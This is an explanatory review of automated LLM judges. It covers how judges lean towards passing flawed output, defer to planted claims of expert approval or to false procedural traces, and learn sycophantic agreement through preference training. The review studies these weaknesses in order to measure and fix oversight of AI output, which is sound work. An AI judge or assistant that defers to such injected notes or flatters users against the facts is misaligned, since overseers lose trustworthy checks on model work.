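# Telling genuine assessment from learned agreement in automated judges of model output

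## What an automated judge does, and two ways it can reach a pass

An automated judge is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that reads another model's output and labels that output acceptable or unacceptable. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model), though some use verifier, validator, evaluator or grader. Developers use judges because models now write far more than people can read.

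A student in a first programming course is asked to add up the numbers from 1 to n, and writes a loop that stops before adding n. A language model, the generator, reads the program, the assignment and the failing tests, and writes a comment for the student, which is the output. The judge receives the same material plus the comment and returns a verdict, valid or invalid. A rule outside the judge, the gate, then acts on the verdict, for instance by showing the student comments judged valid and discarding the rest. The same parts are present when a coding agent (a model that edits files and runs commands) proposes a change to a company's software. The change is the output, and the gate merges it or sends it back.

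Even in the classroom, the judge's task is harder than it looks. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Consensus* that a comment can identify the fault correctly but suggest the wrong fix. For example, it might correctly tell the student that the loop stops too early but advise starting from 0, which would still leave the program printing the wrong sum.

In evaluation, a judge's passes add up to a score for the generator, and *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) notes that such scores feed directly into decisions about releasing a model. In training, the verdict becomes a reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) studies a common setup where the model under training writes several responses to one query and learns from the differences between their scores, so it learns nothing if the judge scores them all the same. Judges also label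 and filter data (*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026) and select machine-written training data (the survey *Agent-as-a-Judge*, 2026). According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), they are also becoming gatekeepers for the deployment of agents.

How common each use is depends on the field. In healthcare, *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) counted 37 studies that used judges for evaluation, nine that used them in multi-agent systems and three that used them as a training reward. None of the uses in training or autonomous decisions had moved past the prototype stage.

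### Genuine assessment and learned agreement

A verdict counts here as genuine assessment if it changes with the quality of the output but not with irrelevant details. Learned agreement is a verdict that comes from a trained tendency to approve, defer to what the input suggests, or match expected labels, whatever the quality of the output.

If the correct repair in the student's comment is replaced with the wrong one, a genuine verdict changes from valid to invalid. It doesn't change if the comment is reworded more politely or gains a line claiming that a teacher has already approved it. Under learned agreement, swapping the repair may make no difference to the verdict, while adding the line about the teacher may make a large difference.

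Both definitions concern behaviour, so a tester can apply them without deciding what a language model understands. Each describes how a judge handles one kind of fault, since the same judge may detect every comment that mentions a variable that isn't in the program but not check whether the suggested repair works.

Neither half of the definition is enough alone. A judge that passes everything is perfectly stable under irrelevant changes, and actual judges can come close to that. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) compared seven judges at settings where each kept its verdict on at least 90% of the edits that should not matter. On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of those edits but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that altered the quality being judged. The best judge changed its verdict on 56.1% of the quality-altering edits.

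Giving stable verdicts over repeated runs is also weak evidence that a judge is assessing the answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave almost the same verdicts every time but favoured answers based on their position in the prompt. Each pair of answers appeared in both orders, so a judge with no position bias would have chosen each position half the time, but Qwen's choices were 19 percentage points away from an even split.

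A judge that habitually rejects answers can also appear to be assessing them. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether answers cited technical standards that were still in force. A judge that objects to every old document will catch every outdated citation. Its habit shows only when it also rejects a matched answer that cites the same document for a date when the document was still current. In their pilot, one open 32-billion-parameter model flagged almost every citation of an old document, regardless of the date it was cited for.

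A judge's written justification is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict, because the justification is itself generated text and may not report what produced the verdict. Some commercial providers also withhold part of the model's reasoning. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, notes that its closed model produced substantial hidden reasoning, which the provider billed for but never returned.

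In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested justifications directly by giving five small open models pairs of summaries with the same content and changing only the labels that stated what kind of system had written each one. The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same, and in two of the models a sizeable share of them took on wording that suited the label. The paper scores the change in the explanations at roughly 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores that high are hard to believe, because under the paper's own formula they would make two explanations of the same verdict less alike than unrelated texts, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. The finding that explanations change with the label seems more reliable than the reported size of the change.

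Asking a judge to list the evidence before giving its verdict does not ensure that the verdict reflects that evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the items for and against a claim before ruling on it. When a judge ruled firmly one way on a claim with conflicting evidence, its own list usually included items pointing the other way. This was less common for the two open-weight judges, occurring in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 such rulings. A justification that names a line of code is still useful because someone can check that line.

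### Three causes of a wrong pass

A false pass occurs when the judge passes an invalid output. It does not prove learned agreement, because a judge that examines outputs properly will still miss some faults. To separate the causes, it helps to think of the judge as gathering evidence that an output is valid and passing the output if the evidence reaches a threshold.

The judge may have been unable to tell whether the output was valid. Its evidence then looks the same for valid and invalid outputs, so no threshold can separate them. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) produced this condition in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* with a puzzle in which an ant follows a list of moves on a grid and the model has to say whether a stated final position is right. They measured how strongly the model favoured YES over NO on each item and computed the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen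 valid item scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. On long paths the model's AUC was 0.54. A classifier trained on its internal activations reached only 0.58, so there was little hidden knowledge to recover.

A judge can also pass a bad output that it can distinguish from a good one, because its threshold for passing is too low. Villuri and colleagues also asked a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and a single change of meaning had made each of the others invalid. The model answered YES every time and so scored exactly 50%. Its lean towards YES was stronger on the valid conclusions, with an AUC of 0.89, but every item fell on the YES side of the threshold. Moving the threshold, by an amount fitted on other logical structures, raised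 accuracy to 81%. This shows that a model that always answers YES can still contain usable evidence about which conclusions are valid, but not how often that happens in practice. A model with 4 billion parameters from the same family answered 93% correctly without any such adjustment.

The judge may also be able to tell that the work is bad but pass it in deference to someone else's claim. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge with tools that opened a database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and scored the work 0.99. When the researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had already found the work incomplete, the judge again confirmed the 200 rows but failed the work. Deference caused a wrong rejection in that case, but it can also cause a wrong pass. Judges also reversed correct rejections when given notes that claimed success,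 though this happened less often than the reverse on four of the five datasets.

These problems need different repairs. A judge that cannot tell whether an output is good needs better information, a tool or a stronger model. A judge with a low threshold needs a higher cut-off, which may take almost no work to set. A judge that defers to the note needs to be shielded from it or made to test it. Low thresholds and deference are the two forms learned agreement takes when the judge gives its verdict. Inability to tell can occur without learned agreement, but a judge that passes everything it cannot decide also has a threshold problem.

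To show that a judge is unable to make a distinction, a test also has to ask about that distinction. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) gave judges explanations of why a system had denied a request. Asked whether the stated reasons were true, three judges rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings hardly separated explanations that would help the requester from those that would not (AUC 0.56 to 0.62). The same prompt also asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. On that question, GPT-6 Luna reached an AUC of 0.97, another judge 0.92, and the third 0.67. The two stronger judges could therefore tell the explanations apart, and their near-blanket approval came from the question about truth.

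### Why high agreement can mean little

Measuring any of this requires ground truth, meaning the correct label for each output, established independently of the judge. Expert reviewers, a test suite, or an official record can supply it. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid outputs that the judge passes, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid outputs that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It depends on the TPR, the TNR, and the base rate, which here is the share of outputs that are invalid.

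Suppose a generator writes 1,000 outputs, of which 75 are invalid, and the judge has a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, figures close to those that Jain and colleagues measured on feedback for student programs. The judge passes 888 of the 925 valid outputs and about 56 of the 75 invalid ones, so its accuracy is about 91%. A judge that passed every output would have an accuracy of 92.5%.

| | Valid outputs passed (of 925) | Invalid outputs rejected (of 75) | Accuracy |
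|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with TPR 96%, TNR 25% | 888 | about 19 | 90.7% |
| Stamp that passes everything | 925 | 0 | 92.5% |

The stamp scores higher because the judge wrongly rejects 37 valid outputs and finds only 19 faults. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were invalid, the same judge would be right on 60.5% and the stamp on 50%. So when nearly all the output was good, a reported 90% agreement with reviewers is very weak evidence that a judge can find faults.

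Accuracy can also lead a team to choose the wrong judge. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety policy. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and the second caught 47, but the second raised fewer false alarms and so had the higher accuracy, about 90% against 85%. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which ranks the first judge higher. In the earlier 1,000-output example, balanced accuracy is 60.5% for the judge and 50% for the stamp, and neither score changes with the base rate.

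A low TNR also makes the difference between generators look smaller than it is. By the formula in the same paper, the difference in their pass rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR + TNR − 1, which is 0.21 here. If a new generator raises the share of valid outputs from 80% to 90%, this judge's pass rate rises by only 2.1 points, from 91.8% to 93.9%.

Many papers report chance-corrected agreement instead. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given how often each rater gives a pass, and divides the difference by its largest possible value. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

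In the example, kappa is about 0.24 for the judge and exactly 0 for the stamp. For comparison, *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between expert annotators who compared answers with a reference. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers with human preferences, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for all 21 judges. Some of that gap may arise because their raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called a tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, and kappa between 0.59 and 0.88 across the ten that reported it.

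*AdversaBench* (2026) explains that when one label dominates, chance agreement rises towards observed agreement, so kappa can fall close to zero even for raters who agree on the hard cases. A low kappa on mostly good output is therefore a reason to investigate further. Where ground truth exists, the two rates are easier to interpret. The TNR is hard to estimate, though, when few outputs are invalid. A team that labels 200 outputs at the example's base rate will find about 15 invalid ones, and will have only those to estimate how well the judge catches faults.

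## How strongly judges lean towards passing

The lenient judge in the 1,000-output example is typical of the 14 models that Jain and colleagues tested on feedback for student programs. Judges of computer-using agents also lean towards passing, though usually less strongly. It is less clear how widely this holds for other kinds of work, because judges in some other studies lean towards rejecting.

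### Judges of feedback on student programs

Jain and colleagues used 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models each commented on every program, and the same models then judged all the comments. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, including GPT-4, Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The experts counted a comment as valid if it identified a problem, suggested a fix, improved the quality of the code or added an explanation the student didn't strictly need. Wrong suggestions counted as invalid, as did remarks about code that wasn't in the program. The share of valid comments ranged from 86.5% to 95.4% across the six models.

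The prompt asked each judge to find the student's mistakes, compare the program with a corrected version, analyse each comment and only then classify it. It also warned that comments might be invalid. Even so, most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments (TPR) and rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones (TNR). The 14 judges unanimously passed 26% or 29% of the invalid comments (the paper gives both figures) and unanimously rejected only 2%. The prompt may have contributed to this, because it attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and used a valid comment in its worked example. Jain and colleagues did not vary either feature.

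Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with the highest TNR of the 14 (53.5%) but the lowest TPR (83.8%). It caught about half the bad comments and rejected roughly one good comment in six.

Lenient judges make a generator look better than it is, and most of the estimates in the study were too high. The largest error, however, was an underestimate of 17.6 percentage points. One judge passed only 75.2% of the comments from Qwen Coder Plus, although 92.8% of all its comments were valid. A team that relies on one judge may therefore get a score that is too high or too low.

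Voting helped somewhat. A simple majority of the 14 judges had a largest error of 14.8 points, mainly because 9.7% of the verdicts were missing or didn't match the required format. Repairing most of these reduced the error to 4.8 points. A minority veto, which marks a comment invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it, reduced the largest error to 2.8 points and raised the TNR from 19.2% under majority voting to 30.9%, with a TPR of 95.5%. Choosing four as the cut-off required human labels.

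The 2.8 points are an error in the estimated share of valid comments, and the error rate on individual comments is much higher. In the 1,000-output example, the veto would wrongly reject about 42 valid outputs and pass about 52 of the 75 invalid ones. Those mistakes nearly cancel in the total, so the estimated share of valid outputs is 93.5% and the true share is 92.5%. That may be accurate enough for comparing generators, but a gate that used the same veto would release more than two-thirds of the invalid outputs.

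Jain and colleagues reduced the estimation error further with a regression. It starts from the fact that a judge's passes come from two sources, valid outputs that it passes correctly and invalid ones that it misses. If g is the share of valid outputs, then:

pass rate = g × TPR + (1 − g) × (1 − TNR)

A team that knows the judge's two rates can solve this for g. In the example, the pass rate is 94.43%, so g is (0.9443 − 0.75) / 0.21, or about 92.5%. Because the divisor is so small, an error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes an error of nearly five points in g.

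The regression therefore uses all the judges together. It fits 14 generator scores and 28 judge rates to the 196 observed pass rates, with a penalty for departing from any available human labels. Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because the fit reproduced the judges' lean. Labels for one generator were enough to match the best vote. With five generators labelled, the error on the sixth averaged 1.2 points over the six possible choices. With at least four generators labelled, the regression beat the best vote whichever ones were chosen.

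This method corrects a generator's score but can't identify which comments are wrong, so it is of little use to a gate. It also assumes that a judge's TPR and TNR are the same for every generator. The study covers one task and uses models that their developers have since replaced. Its rates are good evidence that judges can be severely lenient, but not that a current judge is.

### Judges of web, desktop and robot agents

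*Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) studied judges of agents that operate websites and desktop software. Agents attempted about 1,300 tasks in two simulated environments, VisualWebArena for the web and OSWorld for the desktop. A judge received the task and the full record of the attempt, with screenshots and actions in order, and answered success, partial success or failure. The researchers counted partial success as failure. The ground truth came from scripts that could inspect each environment's hidden state. The researchers had first corrected faults in the web scripts.

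They found that judges often approved failed attempts, a tendency they call agreement bias. They report in their summary that failure detection was "as low as 50%", but in their results table Gemini 2.5 Lite detected only 34% of failures and GPT-4.1 Mini 40%. GPT-5 did best at 78%. The judges recognised between 80% and 96% of the successes. Most attempts in this study were failures (the web agent succeeded on 47% of its tasks and the desktop agent on 22%), so a lenient judge made many more mistakes than it would on the student comments.

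Changing the prompt didn't remove the bias. The researchers tried 28 templates, with different rating scales, reworded labels and randomly ordered criteria. On average across these templates, the judge called about 70% of attempts successful, while the scripts counted 57%. Offering only a choice between success and failure made the bias worse, and including a middle option reduced it a little.

Extra computation also had a limited effect. On the web tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash detected 44% of failures when it answered directly, 47% when it wrote out its reasoning and 55% with its built-in reasoning mode on. Taking the majority of eight answers gave 48%. Voting can help only if a single answer is right more than half the time, and on failed web attempts it was right 48% of the time.

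Andrade and colleagues report that the bias was worse when the judge was weaker or the agent stronger, and that using a judge from a different model family did not eliminate it. Part of their evidence compares the web agent with the less successful desktop agent, so the agents differ in both strength and type of task. But they also report tests with weaker agents on the web tasks. If the pattern holds, it poses a problem for Jain and colleagues' regression, because a judge's TNR on older generators would overstate how well the judge catches a stronger new generator's faults.

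### Writing down what success would look like

Andrade and colleagues propose a remedy called self-grounded verification. The judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a successful attempt would involve. It then receives the full record of the attempt and its own description, and gives a verdict.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain type searches for the product and puts the first result in the cart. An ordinary judge approves this. A judge that has already written that the agent should sort by price and complete the checkout can notice that those steps are missing. If the judge writes its expectations after seeing the attempt, it tends to fit them to what the agent did. According to the researchers, this is why performance fell when a single prompt asked the judge both to write its expectations and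 to evaluate the attempt.

The method raised failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14. GPT-4.1 Mini went from detecting 40% of failures to 65%, and GPT-5 from 78% to 87%. Most judges also became a little stricter with successful attempts. Some of those extra rejections may be reasonable, because the scripts accept an agent that buys the first result without checking the price, as long as that result happens to be the cheapest.

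Better verdicts also helped the agents. When a judge could send unfinished work back with comments, the web agent's success rate rose from 45% to 54% with self-grounded verification, but only to 46% with the ordinary judge. The desktop agent's rose from 22% to 27% with self-grounded verification and to 24% with the ordinary judge. The researchers tested robots only in this way, with the judge signalling when a simulated arm should replan. The arm completed its task in 24% of attempts alone, 16% with the ordinary judge and 32% with self-grounded verification. Each robot figure comes from 50 attempts, so the results differ by at most eight successes and the differences could easily be chance.

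### Measuring discrimination and threshold separately

A judge whose TNR rises while its TPR falls may have become better at recognising faults, or may only be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of discrimination (how well a judge tells faulty output from sound output) and threshold (how readily it rejects output). In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) argues for applying the theory to language models because poor discrimination and a badly placed threshold need different remedies.

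In this theory, valid outputs give the judge more evidence on average than invalid ones, but the amounts vary within each group and form two overlapping bell curves. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With pass as the response:

d-prime = z(TPR) − z(1 − TNR)

c = −(z(TPR) + z(1 − TNR)) / 2

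Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.96) is 1.75. A d-prime of 0 means the judge can't tell valid outputs from invalid ones. A negative c means it passes outputs readily, and a positive c means it is strict. The judge in the 1,000-output example has a d-prime of 1.75 − 0.67, or 1.08, and a c of about −1.21, so it has some ability to discriminate but a very lenient threshold.

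The table applies the formulas to the rates in both studies.

| Judge | TPR | TNR | d-prime | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000-output example | 96% | 25% | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, student feedback | 83.8% | 53.5% | 1.07 | −0.45 |
| Veto by four of 14 judges, student feedback | 95.5% | 30.9% | 1.20 | −1.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, agents | 94% | 55% | 1.68 | −0.71 |
| The same, with self-grounded verification | 88% | 76% | 1.88 | −0.23 |
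| GPT-5, agents | 86% | 78% | 1.85 | −0.15 |
| The same, with self-grounded verification | 85% | 87% | 2.16 | 0.04 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same d-prime as the example judge. It caught more faults because its threshold was stricter, which made it look like a different kind of judge from the rest. The veto combines 14 models but is only slightly better than the example judge, presumably because the models miss many of the same faults. Self-grounded verification seems to have mainly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's threshold.

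A lenient threshold isn't always a mistake. In this theory, the value of c that minimises the total cost of errors is:

c = ln((share invalid × cost of a false pass) / (share valid × cost of a wrong rejection)) / d-prime

If 7.5% of outputs are invalid, d-prime is 1.08, and a false pass is as bad as a wrong rejection, the best c is about −2.3. This is even more lenient than the example judge's threshold, which is why the judge that passed everything had higher accuracy. The example judge's threshold would suit a team that considers a false pass a little over three times as bad as a wrong rejection. If a false pass is ten times as bad, the best c is about −0.2. On the desktop tasks, where 78% of attempts failed, the best threshold would be strict even if both errors were equally bad.

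These values are approximate because the formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread for valid and invalid outputs. Cacioli tested three models on trivia questions, using the probability each model gave its own answer as the evidence. The evidence was more spread out for correct answers than for incorrect ones. If the spreads were equal, z(TPR) would fall one unit for each unit that z(1 − TNR) fell as the threshold became stricter, but the measured slopes were mostly between 0.52 and 0.84.

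If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a slope of 0.6 when judging agents, a stricter threshold alone would have lowered its TPR from 94% to about 89%, close to the 88% that Andrade and colleagues measured. With a slope of 1, the TPR would have fallen to about 84%. So self-grounded verification may have improved this judge's discrimination slightly or not at all. It could still be useful for moving the threshold, since Andrade and colleagues report that calibrating the judge's outputs worked poorly.

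### A threshold that moves on its own

A judge's threshold can also change when the work and the evidence stay the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations in 19 tasks. Each recommendation either met all the user's requirements or broke exactly one. When it broke one, the customer reviews shown to the judge always included one that exposed the fault. The researchers varied only the labels on the reviews and the procedural trace, an account of the steps the assistant claimed to have taken. A judge saw no trace, a four-step summary, a detailed walkthrough, or a walkthrough with an extra claim to have checked the critical requirement. That claim was false whenever the recommendation was wrong.

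A convincing trace made several of the judges stricter. Chen and colleagues treat rejection as the response, so the sign of their c is reversed here, while d-prime stays the same. In the version where reviews did not name the restaurant, c rose from +0.94 with no trace to +1.58 with the most elaborate trace, a detailed walkthrough. D-prime stayed between 2.25 and 2.68. The judges caught nearly every faulty recommendation throughout, but the share of good recommendations that they wrongly rejected rose from 39% to 60%. For every 1,000 recommendations, half of them faulty, the walkthrough led to about seven more correct rejections and 105 more wrong ones than no trace did.

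The size of the change varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of good recommendations with no trace and 96% with the most elaborate trace. The rate rose from 22% to 30% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 26% to 37% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of this strictness was understandable. Without names on the reviews, a judge couldn't tell which restaurant a complaint was about, and judges gave that reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections. Adding the names cut the odds of a wrong rejection to about a third. Even with the names, wrong rejections rose with the length of the trace in the three open-weight models. The prompt may also have encouraged strictness, since it described the judge as an independent quality-control reviewer and warned that the assistant was sometimes wrong.

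The evidence that discrimination stayed constant is weaker than the evidence that the threshold moved. When a judge catches every fault, the estimate of d-prime depends partly on the number of trials and on the correction for perfect scores. The experiment shows that a longer trace didn't make these judges overlook a fault that was in plain view, but it didn't test faults that are hard to find.

### Leaning towards Yes or towards No

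Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for what psychologists call acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a question suggests, and mostly found the opposite. This bias, which many people show when answering surveys, would otherwise be an obvious explanation for lenient judging.

Braun tested models on nine legal text classification tasks, seven in English, one in German and one in Polish, and worded each question in several ways. The neutral wording asked the model to choose between two labels, such as "valid" and "void". The other wordings asked whether the clause was valid, or whether the model agreed or disagreed that it was. In English, switching from the neutral wording to a yes/no question increased the number of answers against the first label by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. The German and Polish tasks showed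 no clear pattern.

Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word No, whatever it means, because No also became more common in four of the five models when they were asked whether they disagreed. That comparison is doubtful because No supports the first label in the "disagree" form, but Braun compares the number of No answers with the number of neutral answers for the second label. Compared with neutral answers for the first label, No became less common in all five models. The English results therefore fit a lean against the proposed label at least as well as a lean towards the word No. Neither lean would make a judge pass more outputs when asked whether an output is valid.

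A later and larger test found no common lean towards Yes or No. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models 14,320 English questions about what follows from statements containing words such as "probably" and "might". They scored each model by taking its accuracy on questions where Yes was correct and subtracting its accuracy on questions where No was correct. A model that always answers Yes scores +1, and one that always answers No scores −1.

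The scores ran from −0.66 to +0.84, with 15 models leaning towards Yes and 14 towards No. Size mattered, but not consistently. Within the Qwen 3 family, the model with 0.6 billion parameters scored +0.84, the 4-billion −0.57, the 8-billion +0.28 and the 14-billion −0.39. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the same models might behave differently with it on.

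Small changes in wording also had large effects. The models were right 52.3% of the time on questions that used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the drop was 61 points. A team that rewrites its judge's prompt, or replaces the model with another from the same family, may therefore change how strongly the judge leans towards passing, and has to measure it again.

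These results make it unlikely that a general preference for Yes explains lenient judging. But none of the questions involved assessing someone else's work, and that task may bring out habits that a yes/no question does not. Andrade and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is one reason judges approve agents' work.

### What a high reliability coefficient can hide

Researchers have begun to describe judges with reliability coefficients from educational testing, some of which can be calculated without correct labels. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that such a coefficient may reveal very little about the judge.

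One of them, KR-20, applies when a judge marks each answer against a checklist of K items:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of the total scores)

Here p is the share of answers that the judge credits with a given item, and the sum runs over all items. The coefficient is high when answers that satisfy one item also tend to satisfy the others, which depends on the answers as well as on the judge.

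Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a ten-item checklist and known correct marks, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark them. On the 180 answers with usable output, KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's marks and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same coefficient. But this judge clearly leaned towards passing. It credited 10.4% of the items missing from the answers and overlooked only 0.1% of those present, so about 84 of its 85 errors favoured the answer.

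A coefficient of 0.52 isn't high, but judges could lean the same way and still get a higher one. Zhu simulated judges that got the same share of marks wrong, 4.72%, on different sets of answers. KR-20 was 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality and 0.68 when they varied widely. On the most varied set, raising the error rate from zero to 5% lowered KR-20 by only 0.04. Errors that recur within an answer can even raise the coefficient, because they widen the differences between total scores. A team could therefore raise it without improving the judge, by adding some excellent and some terrible answers to the test set.

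Zhu recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, both overall and for each line of the checklist, along with the coefficients for the correct marks and the judge's marks. The breakdown by line can help with repairs, since five of the 130 lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. The study used one judge and artificial answers, and it left out 30 answers with unreadable marks, so the error rates may not apply elsewhere. The argument about KR-20 doesn't depend on these rates, because the formula doesn't separate the judge's errors from differences between the answers.

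## How training can teach a judge to agree

The four main ways to make a judge are to prompt a general assistant, fit a reward model to human preferences, fine-tune a model on another model's verdicts, and use reinforcement learning on labelled verdicts. In each case the training rewards matching someone's labels or preferences, so it teaches genuine assessment only where those labels or preferences reflect quality.

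### Four ways to make a judge

Prompting is the simplest way to make a judge, and Jain and colleagues obtained their 14 judges this way. The model isn't trained to judge, so it brings the habits it learned as an assistant. Pre-training teaches an assistant to predict the next piece of text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it to reproduce example responses. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one as better. Some developers finish with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

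A reward model gives each response a score, r, instead of a written verdict. It learns from the same kind of pairs by minimising this loss:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−t), turns the difference in scores, t, into a predicted probability that a labeller prefers the chosen response. The loss depends on this difference and not on the labeller's reasons. It is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the chosen response is two points ahead, and 2.13 if it is two points behind.

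Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this loss for the ideal case of unlimited data. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an assistant to produce responses that a reward model scores highly.) If the model can fit the preferences exactly, the gap between two responses' scores equals the log-odds that labellers prefer one to the other. If 60% of labellers prefer an answer that flatters the user to one that corrects them, the flattering answer scores 0.41 points higher, however many labels the developers collect. The loss also depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt does not change the loss. A reward model therefore has no built-in pass mark, and a team that uses a reward model in a gate has to set the threshold separately.

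A judge fine-tuned on another model's verdicts learns that model's mistakes. Suppose the teacher is the judge from the 1,000-output example, which passed about 56 of the 75 invalid outputs. A student that reproduces its verdicts perfectly will pass the same invalid outputs and still score 100% accuracy when tested against the teacher's labels.

In reinforcement learning on labelled verdicts, the judge writes a verdict and earns a reward if it matches the label. The labels can come from a test suite or an official record, so they may be much better than opinions. But a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct assessment. If 7.5% of outputs are invalid and the judge can't tell which, passing an output earns the reward 92.5% of the time and rejecting it 7.5%. Even with perfect labels, training then favours a judge that passes every output it can't decide on.

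### When labellers make the same mistake

Imagine 1,000 comments on student programs, half of them invalid. The labellers recognise every valid comment but miss the fault in 100 (20%) of the invalid ones. All 100 contain a tidy, convincing-looking block of corrected code that nobody ran. None of the other invalid comments has one.

| Judge | Matches the labels | Is actually right |
|---|---|---|
| Finds every fault | 90% | 100% |
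| Passes anything with a code block, and otherwise finds every fault | 100% | 90% |

Training favours the second judge, and so does a test on new comments if the same people label them. This can happen even when the pattern is less regular. Passing every comment with a code block increases agreement with the labels whenever the labellers missed the fault in more than half of the invalid comments with code blocks. If they missed it in only 100 of 250 such comments, the habit would gain 100 matches and lose 150.

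If the 100 missed faults had nothing visible in common, there would be no such shortcut to learn, and the judge that finds every fault would have the best expected score. Extra labellers help to cancel such scattered mistakes, but they may all make the same mistakes when those mistakes follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that labellers who work under the same conditions can share a bias, and that quality checks based on their agreement do not remove it. For example, three labellers who all skip running the code will agree that the comment is valid.

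### Explanations of sycophancy from 2022 to 2026

Researchers have studied learned agreement mostly as sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to side with its user even when the user is wrong. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that models echoed users' stated views and that larger models tended to do so more. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants and traced part of it to people and reward models, which often preferred well-written sycophantic responses. A response that matched the user's beliefs was more likely to be preferred even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

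This became the usual explanation, and it seemed to fit what happened in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had become too sycophantic. Later accounts attributed this to training that put too much weight on short-term user preferences. Preferences are not the only possible source, though. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that models trained to be warm made 11 percentage points more errors than the originals when users stated false beliefs. Some of that was a general loss of accuracy, since the warm models also made 6.8 points more errors on the plain questions.

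Shapira and colleagues tested how far reward models favour agreement. They used factual questions in which the user leaned towards a wrong answer. For each one, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several responses and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. Training with the same reward model can therefore increase agreement on some questions and reduce it on others.

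Their theory also predicts that the effect is largest where the assistant was initially undecided. If it nearly always corrects a certain mistake, it produces few agreeing responses to reward. For a judge, this suggests that training will do the most damage on outputs whose validity the judge's own evidence doesn't settle.

Human preferences seem to lean towards agreement less than the usual explanation implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the responses were in three sets of human choices. They took the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right.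 On invalid moral claims, it was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the response they like, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which samples annotators from five countries.

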